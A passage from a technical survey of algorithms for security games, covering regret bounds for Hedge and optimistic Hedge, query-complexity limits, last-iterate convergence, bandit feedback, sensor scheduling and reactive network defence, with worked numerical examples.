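More generally, forward greedy's bound is lower than reverse greedy's at every positive curvature c if the game value v is at least a third of r. Since κ is at least 1 − c/2, forward greedy's bound exceeds v by at most (c/2)(r − v), which is at most cv when r is no more than 3v. Reverse greedy's bound exceeds v by cv/(1 − c), which is larger than cv. On all ten networks, the optimal defence leaves between 56% and 78% of the attacks undetected, so the condition holds.

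Reverse greedy's guarantee would be more useful to a defender with enough detectors to catch nearly every attack and little overlap between their ranges. The French tests did not reach that situation, and forward greedy still gave lower losses in them with as many as 100 detectors.

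## How fast the gap to equilibrium can shrink

Even with exact best responses, Hedge's learning error falls only in proportion to 1/√T. No learning rule can guarantee a faster rate against an arbitrary opponent. But a computer solving a game plays both sides, so it can use rules that make each side easy for the other to predict. The gap then falls in proportion to 1/T. Methods without regret guarantees can shrink it even faster.

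### The limit against an arbitrary opponent

Suppose two sites are each worth 1, and the guard tosses a fair coin every morning to decide where to stand. Each strike then succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever rule the attacker uses, so the expected gain over T days is T/2. But the guard will usually have stood at one site less often than the other, and striking that site every day would have gained about T/2 + 0.4√T on average. Every rule therefore has an expected regret of about 0.4√T against this guard. Over 10,000 days that is 40, compared with Hedge's bound of 59, which leaves little room for improvement. With many sites, each left open or closed by its own coin toss, the best site's total gain exceeds the average by about √(T ln n / 2), which is Hedge's bound.

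This regret comes from random draws, which no rule can forecast. A computer that plays both sides can work with the mixtures themselves instead of draws from them. If both sides learn with small steps, the mixtures change only slightly between rounds, so each round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's.

### Counting the last payoff twice

*Optimistic Hedge*, which Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced in 2013, uses this forecast. As *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes it, the rule counts the most recent payoffs twice, the second time as a prediction. The attacker's probability qₜ(j) is proportional to

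> exp(η [g₁(j) + g₂(j) + … + gₜ₋₁(j) + gₜ₋₁(j)]),

where gₛ(j) is the gain that strike j would have earned in round s. The defender does the same with losses and a minus sign. From one round to the next, each weight changes by the factor

> exp(η [2gₜ₋₁(j) − gₜ₋₂(j)]).

If the gain from a site has just fallen from 4 to 3, plain Hedge multiplies the site's weight by exp(3η). Optimistic Hedge multiplies it by exp(2η), as if the fall would continue.

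The benefit shows up when we add the two regrets. Scale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, let both sides use a step of 1/2, and let m be the number of defences and n the number of attacks. Write Δp for the total of (change in the defence)² over all rounds, where the change from one round to the next is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Let Δq be the same total for the attack. A lemma of Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, then gives

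> R(attacker) ≤ 2 ln n + 1/2 + Δp/2 − Δq/2
>
> R(defender) ≤ 2 ln m + 1/2 + Δq/2 − Δp/2.

The attacker's forecast is wrong only to the extent that the defence has moved, so Δp appears as a cost in the first line. The attacker also gets a credit for its own movement, −Δq/2. In the second line the roles are reversed, so each side's credit pays for the other side's forecast errors. Adding the lines cancels all the movement, and dividing by T gives

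> equilibrium gap ≤ (2 ln m + 2 ln n + 1)/T.

In the three-site game, this guarantees a gap of 0.1 after 162 rounds, compared with about 7,910 if both sides run plain Hedge. With 10 guards, 100 targets and one strike, reaching a gap of 1% of the payoff range takes about 3,560 rounds instead of 294,000.

Tsuchiya also shows that when one side has far more strategies than the other, the guarantee improves if the side with more strategies takes larger steps and the other takes smaller ones, with the product of the two step sizes kept at 1/4. In the example with 100 targets, steps of about 1.26 for the defender and 0.20 for the attacker reduce the number of rounds from 3,560 to about 2,440. With both steps at 1/2, the analysis cannot be improved, because Tsuchiya constructs games in which the two regrets add up to at least 2 ln m + 2 ln n, minus an amount that vanishes as T grows.

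The faster rate depends on both sides following the rule. Against an opponent who keeps jumping between strategies, Δp grows in proportion to T, and with a fixed step of 1/2 the attacker's bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks. This is not a problem in a simulation, which controls both sides, but a defender who learns against a real attacker would need a smaller step, and the rate would return to 1/√T.

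### Counting queries to the payoff matrix

Researchers often compare these methods by the number of *matrix-vector products* they use. In one such query, the program picks a mixture for each side and learns what every pure strategy would earn against the opponent's mixture. One round of Hedge for both sides uses one query. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Queries for a gap of ε | At ε = 0.01 |
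|---|---|---|
| Hedge | ε^(−2) | 10,000 |
| Mirror prox (2004), optimistic Hedge | ε^(−1) | 100 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025 | ε^(−8/9) | 60 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues, 2026 | ε^(−2/3) | 22 |

For the three-site game with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the bound for optimistic Hedge at ε = 0.01 is 539 rounds once constants are included, compared with 100 from 1/ε alone.

Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox takes a trial step, finds the payoffs there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. For twenty years nobody improved on its rate, and there were reasons to think nobody could, including a theorem of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim that learning rules for the two sides cannot in general bring the gap of the average strategies below order 1/T. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) avoid this limit in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*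 (first released in 2025), because only their algorithm's final answer has to have a small gap, and the mixed strategies it tries along the way can have any regret.

Their program replaces the game with a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving far from the current mixtures. A search finds a penalty that makes the next game stable enough to solve accurately with few queries. While solving it, the program builds up an estimate of the payoff matrix. If a query brings it no closer to a solution, that query must have revealed an error in the estimate, which the program then corrects. The number of such queries is limited because the matrix contains a limited amount of information. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026), by the same three researchers, reached ε^(−2/3), partly by carrying information about the matrix from one easier game to the next.

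No deterministic method can beat this last rate by more than logarithmic factors. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, first proved a lower bound of ε^(−2/5) for zero-sum games and raised it to ε^(−2/3) in a 2026 revision. The bound applies to very large games. In a small one, a program can read the whole matrix, which takes three queries in the three-site game.

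Kornowski and Shamir also consider programs that get less information per query. This case applies to security games when the attacker runs Hedge and the defender best-responds, because the program then gets the payoffs of only one defence in each round. Kornowski and Shamir show that a deterministic program with this kind of access needs on the order of ε^(−2) queries in the worst case, again ignoring logarithmic factors. So if the defender has only a best-response oracle, no deterministic update for the attacker can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

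Karmarkar and colleagues note that their results reduce the number of queries but do not immediately improve running time or memory use, because their methods do more work between queries.

### What the 2026 lower bound adds

These query bounds describe what happens as ε shrinks. They do not explain why the guarantee for optimistic Hedge also contains the logarithm of the number of strategies. Until November 2026, it was possible that some other learning rule could avoid the logarithm. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, ruled this out for every deterministic pair of learning rules, even if each side can see everything the other side has seen and done. For any such pair there is a game, with payoffs between −1 and 1, in which the average strategies after T rounds have a gap of at least

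> log₂(min(m, n)) / (12T),

provided T is at least log₂(min(m, n)).

The proof fills in the payoff matrix as the two rules run. Each round adds terms that leave the payoffs from earlier rounds unchanged. Deterministic rules would therefore make the same choices on the finished matrix. The construction also reserves one strategy for each side that the rules have not found, which adds at least 1/3 to the sum of the regrets in every round. Keeping these strategies hidden eliminates about half of the remaining candidates each round, so the construction can continue for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of strategies on the side that has fewer. Tsuchiya obtained the final form of the construction with the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

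The finished game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, so the difficulty is finding the right strategies among many rather than mixing them in the right proportions.

If both sides have d strategies, the upper and lower bounds grow with the logarithm of d but differ by a factor of more than 30. For games with unequal numbers of strategies, m and n, Tsuchiya proves a lower bound proportional to √(ln m × ln n) on the larger of the two regrets. This matches the upper bound for optimistic Hedge with the unequal steps, up to a constant, unless one side has far fewer strategies than the other. If one side has only two strategies, there are rules whose regrets never exceed 4, however many the other side has.

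The same argument shows that a deterministic program needs at least log₂(min(m, n))/48 queries to reach a gap of 1/6. With a million strategies on each side, that is less than one query, so the bound is more informative about how the number of queries grows than about any game of practical size. The result does not cover programs that make random choices, because those choices could change the matrix that the proof builds. Tsuchiya leaves this case open.

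All these lower bounds assume that the program starts with no information about the matrix. If a defender has k interchangeable guards and knows the value of each site, Emadi and Bhattacharya's formula gives the exact solution without any learning.

### Why the latest mixture goes round in circles

The rates so far, apart from those for the query methods, apply to average strategies. Two sites worth 1 each and a single guard show why plain Hedge's latest mixture circles the equilibrium instead of settling there. At equilibrium, both sides choose each site half the time. Suppose the guard is at site 1 with probability 1/2 + u and the attacker strikes it with probability 1/2 + w, where u and w are small. One round of Hedge changes these deviations to approximately

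> u + ηw/2 and w − ηu/2.

The guard moves towards the site that the attacker favours, while the attacker moves away from the site that the guard favours. The pair (u, w) therefore circles (0, 0). It also drifts outwards, because each round multiplies the sum of the squared deviations by 1 + η²/4. With a step of 0.5, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 3.1% per round. Deviations on opposite sides of the circle largely cancel in the average.

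Optimistic Hedge replaces w in the first formula with twice its current value minus its previous value, and does the same with u in the second. Each side then reacts to where the other is heading. With the same step of 0.5, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 3.4% per round.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, describe this geometrically for games with a single equilibrium that uses every strategy. They track the running totals that determine the players' mixtures, and assign each combination of totals an energy that is lowest at equilibrium. Each step of plain Hedge is a straight line tangent to a contour of this energy, so it ends at a slightly higher energy. The optimistic correction turns each step inwards, so the energy falls.

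### Stalling near the edge

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves that Optimistic Hedge converges to equilibrium for any sufficiently small fixed step, even if the game has several equilibria. The proof gives no rate. Orabona also points out that when the mixtures slow down, they may only be close to the edge of the strategy space, where some probabilities are almost zero, rather than close to equilibrium.

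Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, found a game with two strategies per side in which this delay can be as long as one likes. It can be read as a security game with two sites worth 1 each. The defender can either patrol both sites or guard site 1 completely:

| | Strike site 1 | Strike site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol both sites** | 0.51 | 0.5 |
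| **Guard site 1 only** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium the defender patrols 99% of the time, and the attacker strikes site 1 with probability 0.495. If both sides start with equal probabilities, learning proceeds as follows:

1. Site 2 is much the better target at first, so the attacker moves towards it. The defender responds by patrolling almost all the time.
2. Against the patrol, site 1 pays only 0.01 more than site 2. The attacker returns to site 1 very slowly, and in the meantime the patrol builds up a large lead in the defender's running totals.
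3. Once strikes on site 1 become frequent enough, guarding that site completely is the better choice. But it first has to make up the patrol's lead, so the defender goes on patrolling while the attacker moves far past the equilibrium.

By then the gap is large again, and a new cycle begins. The cycles get smaller, but replacing the 0.01 difference with a smaller δ lengthens the delay to at least about 1/δ rounds. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of strategies and rounds can guarantee a small gap for the latest mixture. In one simulation, the probability of the defender's main strategy came within e^(−50) of 1, so Cai and colleagues had to calculate with 1,000 digits.

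They blame the delay on a lack of *forgetfulness*, meaning that old payoffs count as much as recent ones. *Optimistic gradient descent-ascent* avoids the problem. It adds multiples of the payoffs directly to the probabilities, again with a forecast, and then projects the result back to a valid mixture. Once a probability reaches zero, further bad results cannot lower it, so the strategy can return quickly when conditions change. The gap of the algorithm's latest mixture falls at least as fast as 1/√T in every game, but the constant in this bound grows polynomially with the number of strategies rather than logarithmically.

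Lazarsfeld and colleagues calculated how serious the delay is. Their energy surface is almost flat where some probabilities are close to zero, so the optimistic correction hardly lowers the energy there. Let s be the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Leaving out constants, the distance from equilibrium (measured by relative entropy) falls as

> exp(−T × exp(−1/s)),

and they prove that this dependence on s is the best possible. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 22,000 rounds to reduce the distance by a factor of e if s is 0.1, and about 485 million if s is 0.05. Good defences often visit minor sites only rarely, so small values of s are to be expected in security games.

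The best round so far can have a much smaller gap than the latest one. For games with two strategies per side, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest gap in the first T rounds is at most of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, however close the equilibrium probabilities are to 0 or 1. The mixtures played in that round may still be far from the equilibrium probabilities.

*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) studies another variant of Hedge. Each side first takes a very large trial step, which brings it close to a best response to the opponent's current mixture. It then takes a small real step against the opponent's trial mixture. The gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, though the factor depends on the game. The proof of convergence to an exact equilibrium requires that equilibrium to be unique.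 In experiments the method matched or beat optimistic gradient descent-ascent. The paper also proves that the method is not a no-regret rule, so it is suitable for solving a game but not for playing against an unknown opponent.

### When the average is enough

A defender who computes a schedule before using it can take the average of the coverage vectors from the simulated rounds. The worst-case guarantee applies directly to this average, and losses in the simulated rounds do no actual harm. Computing the average requires only one running total per site.

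The latest mixture matters if the defender uses each mixture while still learning. An attacker who has worked out this week's probabilities can exploit them, even if the average over the year would have been safe. The latest mixture also matters when the program stores strategies in a form that is hard to average, such as the weights of a neural network.

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each side runs a learning rule privately and plays the running average of the resulting mixtures, so the latest mixture played is itself the average. The rule requires the payoffs against the opponent's newest private mixture, which the opponent has not played. Because payoffs are linear in the probabilities, each side can calculate these by subtraction from the payoffs against the last two averages. If a strike gains 2.5 against the average of nine defences and 2.4 against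 the average of ten, it would gain 10 × 2.4 − 9 × 2.5 = 1.5 against the tenth alone. With optimistic Hedge as the private rule, the gap of the mixtures played is at most of order (ln m + ln n)/t in every round t, as Tsuchiya (2025) explains. This guarantee requires both sides to follow the procedure, so a defender cannot rely on it against a real attacker.

### The cost of a round

With 10 guards and 100 targets, optimistic Hedge can still use one multiplier per site, with the latest savings counted twice. The table for k-site sets then gives the exact coverage of each site. This takes a few thousand operations per round, or very roughly ten million for the 3,560 rounds that guarantee a gap of 1%. If the attacker runs plain Hedge and the defender best-responds, the same guarantee takes about 23,000 rounds, but each round takes only a few hundred operations, or several million in total. At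 this accuracy, the method with the slower rate therefore needs no more computation than optimistic Hedge. For a gap of 0.1%, optimistic Hedge needs ten times as many rounds and the other method a hundred times as many, so optimistic Hedge needs less computation.

The advantage is harder to obtain for families of defence sets whose coverage the computer cannot calculate exactly. If each side learns from single random draws, as in the method for general matroids, the draws bring back the randomness of the coin-tossing guard, and the gap again shrinks at the 1/√T rate. The methods of Karmarkar and colleagues would also need a compact way to store their estimate of a payoff matrix with 17 trillion rows.

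### Realistic and random test games

Worst-case rates reveal little about how quickly a method solves a typical security game, and researchers have often tested their methods on games with random payoffs. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) provides more realistic test games built from public data. In one group, rangers protect elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, and the targets come from the recorded movements of six animals. In another, police protect infrastructure in New York, and each target's value depends on its type and the number of people living nearby.

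They compared the double oracle method with three forms of *regret matching* on these games and on randomised versions of them. Regret matching is a no-regret rule that plays each strategy with probability proportional to its regret so far, ignoring strategies with negative regret. An improved version, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero, so a strategy that has done badly for a long time can return quickly. The third version adds a forecast. They did not test Hedge.

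All four methods converged faster on the realistic zero-sum games than on the random ones, and the difference was largest for the two improved forms of regret matching. On the random versions of the New York games, the double oracle method often oscillated instead of converging. The realistic park games also had simpler solutions, which mixed about 40–60% as many strategies as those of the random games when Krever and colleagues listed whole patrol routes, and about 50–70% as many when they listed the sets of targets each patrol could protect.

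In games that are not zero-sum, random payoffs had a different effect. In the New York game with patrols that protect several targets, the defence in the realistic version mixed 14 strategies and lost 0.408 on average. The randomised versions needed only one or two strategies and lost between 0.013 and 0.032. Krever and colleagues explain this with a theorem about games whose payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A defender who commits to the best of n single strategies can expect a payoff of 1 − 1/(n + 1), because the attacker's best reply to one of them will happen to give the defender a high payoff. In the park game, the random versions also needed far fewer strategies, but in two of the three the defender did slightly worse than in the realistic game.

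Random games can therefore make a method look too slow in the zero-sum case and a defender's problem look too easy in the general case. The realistic games also have limits. Their target values come from a formula because the values security agencies use are not public. Some are trivial because no patrol can reach certain targets in time. The number of patrol routes grows so quickly with patrol length that the full payoff matrix soon becomes too large to compute.

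## Learning when payoffs are unknown or costly to measure

The algorithms described so far need a payoff for every combination of defence and attack. Some defenders have only rough estimates of these payoffs, or need many runs of a simulator to work out each one. Others learn them only when attacks happen.

A defender can use a no-regret rule for planning or during real operations. For planning, a computer plays both sides of a known game and the defender deploys the average strategy. From the first day, the equilibrium gap limits the expected loss, whatever the attacker does. In real operations, the defender runs the rule against actual attackers, with perhaps one round per day. The average loss exceeds that of the best fixed defence in hindsight by at most the average regret. It also exceeds the game value v by at most that amount, because some fixed defence holds any given mix of attacks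 to v or less.

Suppose the defender in the three-site game runs Hedge for 100 days and learns each evening where the attacker struck. Hedge's bound limits the average regret to about 0.45, so the expected loss averages at most 2.85 per day. Against an attacker who always strikes site 1, the defender would lose at most 0.45 per day on average, whereas the planned defence (0.6, 0.4, 0) would lose 2.4 per day. The drawback of learning in operation is that the defender actually suffers the early losses.

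### When the payoffs are wrong

Suppose a planner's estimate of every payoff is within δ of the truth. Let Â be the estimated matrix, p̂ an optimal defence for it, and p\* an optimal defence for the true matrix A. Then

> maxⱼ A(p̂, j) ≤ maxⱼ Â(p̂, j) + δ
>
> ≤ maxⱼ Â(p\*, j) + δ
>
> ≤ maxⱼ A(p\*, j) + 2δ = v + 2δ.

The middle step holds because p̂ is optimal for Â. The computed defence therefore concedes at most δ more than the planner expected, and at most 2δ more than the best possible defence. If learning stopped at a gap of ε, the defence may concede up to ε more.

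For example, a planner who believes sites 1 and 2 are both worth 5 will guard each half the time and expect a loss of 2.5. The true values are 6 and 4, so the attacker can gain 3 at site 1. This is 0.5 more than the planner expected and 0.6 more than the optimal loss of 2.4, within the respective limits of 1 and 2.

The factor of 2 is necessary in general. Suppose there is only one possible attack, and two defences have true losses of 0 and 2δ. If the planner estimates both losses at δ, the defences look equally good, and the planner may choose the worse one. Errors can also add up across sites, so an error of δ in each site's value can change the payoff of an attack with r strikes by rδ.

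### Measuring only the payoffs that matter

In some computer-security games, a strategy is a program for attacking or defending a network, and the only way to find a payoff is to run a simulator many times. The double oracle method still works if each new strategy comes from a training run, but the number of payoffs to measure grows with the number of attack programs multiplied by the number of defence programs.

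Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce this cost with Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, which measures some payoffs and predicts the rest. They study general-sum games, in which each player has a separate payoff matrix, and measure the quality of a solution by its *exploitability*, the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategy. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium gap is the sum of these two gains, so low exploitability also means that the defence is nearly optimal. Low exploitability does not guarantee this in a general-sum game, where the attacker might be able to switch to a strategy that is no better for the attacker but far worse for the defender.

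The earlier bound for such games, by Tuyls and colleagues, is twice the largest payoff error anywhere in the matrix. Lanier and colleagues weight the errors by how often the opponent uses each strategy. If q̂ is the computed attack and e(i, j) is the error in the defender's payoff for defence i and attack j, the defender can gain at most

> 2 maxᵢ Σⱼ q̂(j) |e(i, j)|

by switching, plus any error left by the program that solved the estimated game. The same holds for the attacker with the roles exchanged. Errors in a player's payoffs against strategies that the opponent never uses therefore do not count.

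If the computed mixtures use s of the m defences and r of the n attacks, the number of payoffs that matter is

> m r + n s − r s.

In the three-site game each side uses two strategies, so eight of the nine payoffs matter, all except the one where the guard and the attacker both choose site 3. Bigger games with simple solutions can have many more payoffs that don't need to be measured.

The equilibrium isn't known in advance, so the program has to estimate which payoffs matter. It trains several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far and solves many plausible versions of the game. It then measures payoffs that are used heavily in those solutions and that the networks predict differently. About 15% of the time, it measures a randomly chosen payoff instead. Lanier and colleagues prove that some randomness is necessary, because two strategies can be indistinguishable to the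 networks and still have very different payoffs.

They tested the method on three artificial games with 21 strategies per side. Two have the same payoffs, which depend on a hidden quality of each strategy, but only one gives the networks useful descriptions of the strategies. The third is a Colonel Blotto game with five soldiers and three battlefields, which the two colonels value differently. In the main test, the program could measure 5% of the payoffs each time the lists grew. The table gives the average exploitability after 12 rounds, as a fraction of the payoff range:

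| Game | Payoffs that matter | Regret-weighted sampling | Best rival with the same budget | Measuring every listed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality, useful descriptions | 80 of 441 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Colonel Blotto | 360 of 441 | 0.082 | 0.222 | 0.045 |

Measuring everything took about three times as many simulator runs. It gave a clearly better result in Blotto, where most payoffs matter, but the difference in the first game was not statistically significant. The method lost its advantage when the descriptions were useless, reaching 0.060 in a smaller test, compared with 0.053 for the same rival.

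On these games the older bound typically overestimated the exploitability by a factor of 11.4. The new bound typically overestimated it by a factor of 2.3, but calculating it requires the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues also give a certificate that needs only measured payoffs, but making it precise takes many simulator runs. With 30 strategies per side and four runs per payoff, the allowance for noise alone is about half the payoff range. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 512 runs per payoff.

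The method also did best at the smallest budgets on two network-security simulators. In one, the attacker hides instructions in text that AI agents read. On a third simulator, it had no advantage because random noise was larger than the differences between payoffs.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

Under *bandit feedback*, the player sees only the payoff of the chosen action. For example, a ranger who finds no snares in one valley does not learn what a patrol of the next valley would have found. Hedge can't run directly on such feedback because it needs a payoff for every action.

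The usual remedy is to divide the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and to record zero for every other action. Suppose the attacker always strikes site 2, and the guard visits it with probability 0.1 and prevents a loss of 4 on each visit. The program records 4/0.1 = 40 for site 2 on days when the guard goes there and zero on other days, so the average is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is the true payoff of visiting site 2.

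Individual estimates are very noisy, however. Their standard deviation in this example is 12, and it would be about 40 if the guard visited only 1% of the time. Many algorithms therefore try every action with some minimum probability, or add a small constant to the probability they divide by. The constant makes the estimates slightly too low but keeps them from becoming very large. With such corrections, the average regret still falls as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square root of the number of strategies, whereas with full feedback it grows with the square root of that number's logarithm.

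### Why the latest strategy improves more slowly

Bandit feedback makes it much harder for the last iterate to converge than for the average. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove this with a family of two-by-two games. The entries are the attacker's chances of gaining 1, and h is an unknown number between −1/12 and 1/12:

| | Strike site 1 | Strike site 2 |
|---|---|---|
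| **Defence A** | 2/3 − h | 1/3 + h |
| **Defence B** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

At equilibrium, the attacker strikes each site half the time and both defences have a loss of exactly 1/2, whatever the value of h. The defender therefore can't infer h from its losses, even though the optimal probability of defence A depends on h, ranging from 0.4 to about 0.67.

The defender can learn h only if the attacker departs from equilibrium. If the attacker strikes site 1 with probability 1/2 + u, h changes the expected loss of defence A by 2uh. Detecting this change takes on the order of 1/(uh)² rounds. An attacker who is free to experiment can keep u large, so the defender can estimate h with an error of order T^(−1/2) after T rounds. But if both sides must stay close to equilibrium in every round, u can be at most about h. Detection then takes on the order of 1/h⁴ rounds, which leaves an error of order T^(−1/4).

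This rate applies to the root-mean-square equilibrium gap. For the expected gap, the limit is T^(−1/3), because rare rounds of heavy experimentation raise a mean less than a root mean square. Ignoring constants, reaching a root-mean-square gap of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds for the last iterate, compared with 10,000 for the average iterate.

The result assumes that neither side sees the other's actions. If both did, they could estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and the T^(−1/2) rate would return. Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but the two players must share a random number so that they experiment at the same time, which is easy in a simulation but impossible with a real enemy. Another of their algorithms needs no shared number but achieves the rate only near a final round chosen in advance. For three strategies per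 side, its bound guarantees a gap of at most a tenth of the payoff range after about 94 million rounds.

### Scheduling sensors of unknown quality

Real sensors often provide more than bandit feedback. Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025), in *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*, model cameras or similar devices at fixed points on a map. The defender chooses which way each one faces, and an intruder chooses a path from a start to a destination. Let V(s) be the number of points on the path that sensor s watches, and d(s) its chance of detecting the intruder at each. The payoff is

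> Σ V(s) ln(1 − d(s)) + c − r,

summed over the sensors, where c is the cost of the chosen directions and r the cost of the path. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that every sensor misses the intruder.

The logarithm turns the payoff into a sum over the sensors, so Hedge can keep separate weights for each sensor, much like the site multipliers. With eight sensors and four directions each, it needs only 32 weights for all 65,536 schedules. But the logarithm also changes the defender's aim, so an equilibrium of this game may not minimise the chance of a missed intrusion. For example, a defence that misses every intruder on half the days and 1% of them on the others has the same average log miss rate as one that always misses 10%, yet it misses about half of all intruders.

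Bhargav and colleagues call their version of the algorithm *distributed weighted majority*. The intruder had 50 possible paths in their tests, and the target gap was 0.001:

| Sensors | Schedules | Linear program | One weight per schedule | Weights for each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3.2 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| 5 | 1,024 | 75.7 s | 12.2 s | 6.1 s |
| 8 | 65,536 | Not run | 365 s | 11.8 s |

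A software licence limited the size of the linear programs. The absolute times are hard to explain, because the paper's formula requires about 22 million rounds for eight sensors, and the method with one weight per schedule would have needed about 4 billion updates a second on a laptop. The advantage of separate weights is still what we would expect from the number of updates.

In a second set of algorithms, the defender does not know the detection probabilities. After each intrusion, the defender learns the path and which sensors detected the intruder. If all the sensors are equally reliable, every reading helps estimate the same detection probability. The defender solves the game with the current estimate, plays the resulting strategy and updates the estimate. The payoff error after t rounds is of order 1/√t, so the total error over T rounds is of order √T.

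Here regret means the total loss above the game value. Bhargav and colleagues bound each round's excess loss by five times the payoff error if the intruder plays the equilibrium, and by twice the error otherwise. The 2δ argument for wrong payoffs gives a bound of twice the error in both cases.

In 1,000-round runs of this algorithm on random games with a true detection probability of 0.8, the regret grew more and more slowly, and was higher against an equilibrium intruder than against a random one. The theoretical bound is of little use at this length because, even with the smaller constant and 95% confidence, it allows an average excess of about 29 per round, while the detection part of the payoff varies by only about 16.

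If the sensors differ, the defender also has to try out the ones it knows little about. The algorithm assumes each sensor is as good as its record plausibly allows, which leads it to try little-used sensors. With S sensors, D directions and J paths, the regret is of order √(S²DJT), apart from logarithms. A general method that ignores the sensors' separate contributions has a bound of order √(D^S·JT). For eight sensors and four directions, the first is 16 times smaller.

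### Defending in response to attacks

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, ask whether a company that reacts to attacks can do as well as one that plans ahead. They model the company's systems as a network whose links are steps an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The attacker follows a path and collects a reward at each point along it. The defender divides a budget B among the links. Spending d on a link adds d/w to the attacker's cost of using it, where w measures how hard the link is to defend.

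The reactive defender begins with no defence and no knowledge of the network. After each attack, it learns which links the attacker used and shifts some of its budget to those links using a multiplicative rule like Hedge. It never learns the attacker's rewards. The attacker may see the current budget allocation before choosing a path, and need not behave rationally.

Let E be the number of links and W the average of 1/w. Barth and colleagues prove that, after T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds the profit against the best fixed division of the budget by at most

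> B √(ln E / (2T)) + B (ln E + W)/T.

With 1,000 links, all with w = 1, this is about 12% of the budget after 365 attacks.

They also compare the attacker's *return on attack*, the total reward divided by the total cost. For any positive α, the return against the reactive defence is eventually at most 1 + α times the return against any fixed defence. With 1,000 links and a single way into the network, again with w = 1, the theorem guarantees a ratio of at most 2 after about 2,300 attacks and at most 1.1 after about 71,000.

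A reactive defence can also beat a planned one. If 50 servers look alike and only one holds anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which must spread the budget evenly. Attacking the valuable server then costs a fiftieth of what it would if the whole budget protected it. A reactive defender finds that server by watching where attacks go, but has to detect the attacks, survive them and be able to move resources freely. Barth and colleagues accept that the approach is unsuitable if one attack could be catastrophic.

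### Patrolling without prior knowledge

Rangers and fisheries inspectors may not know how valuable each area is or what happened in the areas they did not visit. *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) adapts follow-the-perturbed-leader to this case by applying it to estimated rewards. On some days the defender instead picks at random from a list of patrols that together cover every area.

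The estimates again require dividing by the probability of protecting each site, but there is no simple formula for that probability when the choice is noisy. The program instead simulates the choice repeatedly until it includes the site. If the probability is p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the program can multiply by the number of attempts instead of dividing by p. A cap on attempts prevents the program from running forever.

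For n sites, k guards and m strikes per round, Xu and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(k m min(k, m) T ln n) over T rounds. This cannot be right when there are many sites. Suppose one guard must protect 10,000 sites, and the attacker strikes the same unknown site, worth 1, in every round for 10,000 rounds. Any search takes about 5,000 rounds on average to find the site, so the regret is at least about 5,000, but their explicit formula gives about 740. The proof wrongly applies a limit on the true rewards to the estimated ones, which can be much larger because of the division. A correct bound has to grow much faster with the number of sites.

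The algorithm may still work well when the rounds greatly outnumber the sites. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 sites and 10 guards for 1,000 rounds, with 1, 5 or 15 strikes per round and five types of attacker. Average regret fell in every case. Without the random patrols, the algorithm failed to converge against attackers who always struck the same sites and against those who best-responded to the defender's past patrols. A rival method that knew the attackers' payoffs and fitted a model of human behaviour did slightly better against two of the five types. Each published curve shows a single randomly generated game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

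Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, consider a defender who sees only one total payoff per round from several attackers whose number, types and strikes keep changing. Each candidate defence's payoff is a combination of the payoffs of a few basic defences, so each observed total helps to estimate them all. The regret grows as √T, which Chen and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. However, the defender must know every attacker type's payoffs to predict which sites each would strike. The computation can also be slow, since the general problem of learning against changing attacker types is NP-hard (*Learning in Auctions*, 2015).

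## When the attacker differs from the model

A zero-sum model assumes that the attacker wants only to hurt the defender as much as possible. Real attackers may want publicity, money or revenge on a particular site, and they may be able to strike more times than the planner expected.

The minimax defence limits the defender's expected loss even when the attacker's motives differ from those in the model. If the payoff matrix records the defender's true losses, no attack in the matrix, or mixture of them, can cause an expected loss above the game value v. This bound can fail if the matrix contains the wrong losses or omits something the attacker can do, such as striking more sites than the modelled budget allows.

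### The price of assuming the worst

Suppose the defender in the three-site game still loses 6, 4 or 1 from a successful strike, but the attacker values site 1 much less than the defender does:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
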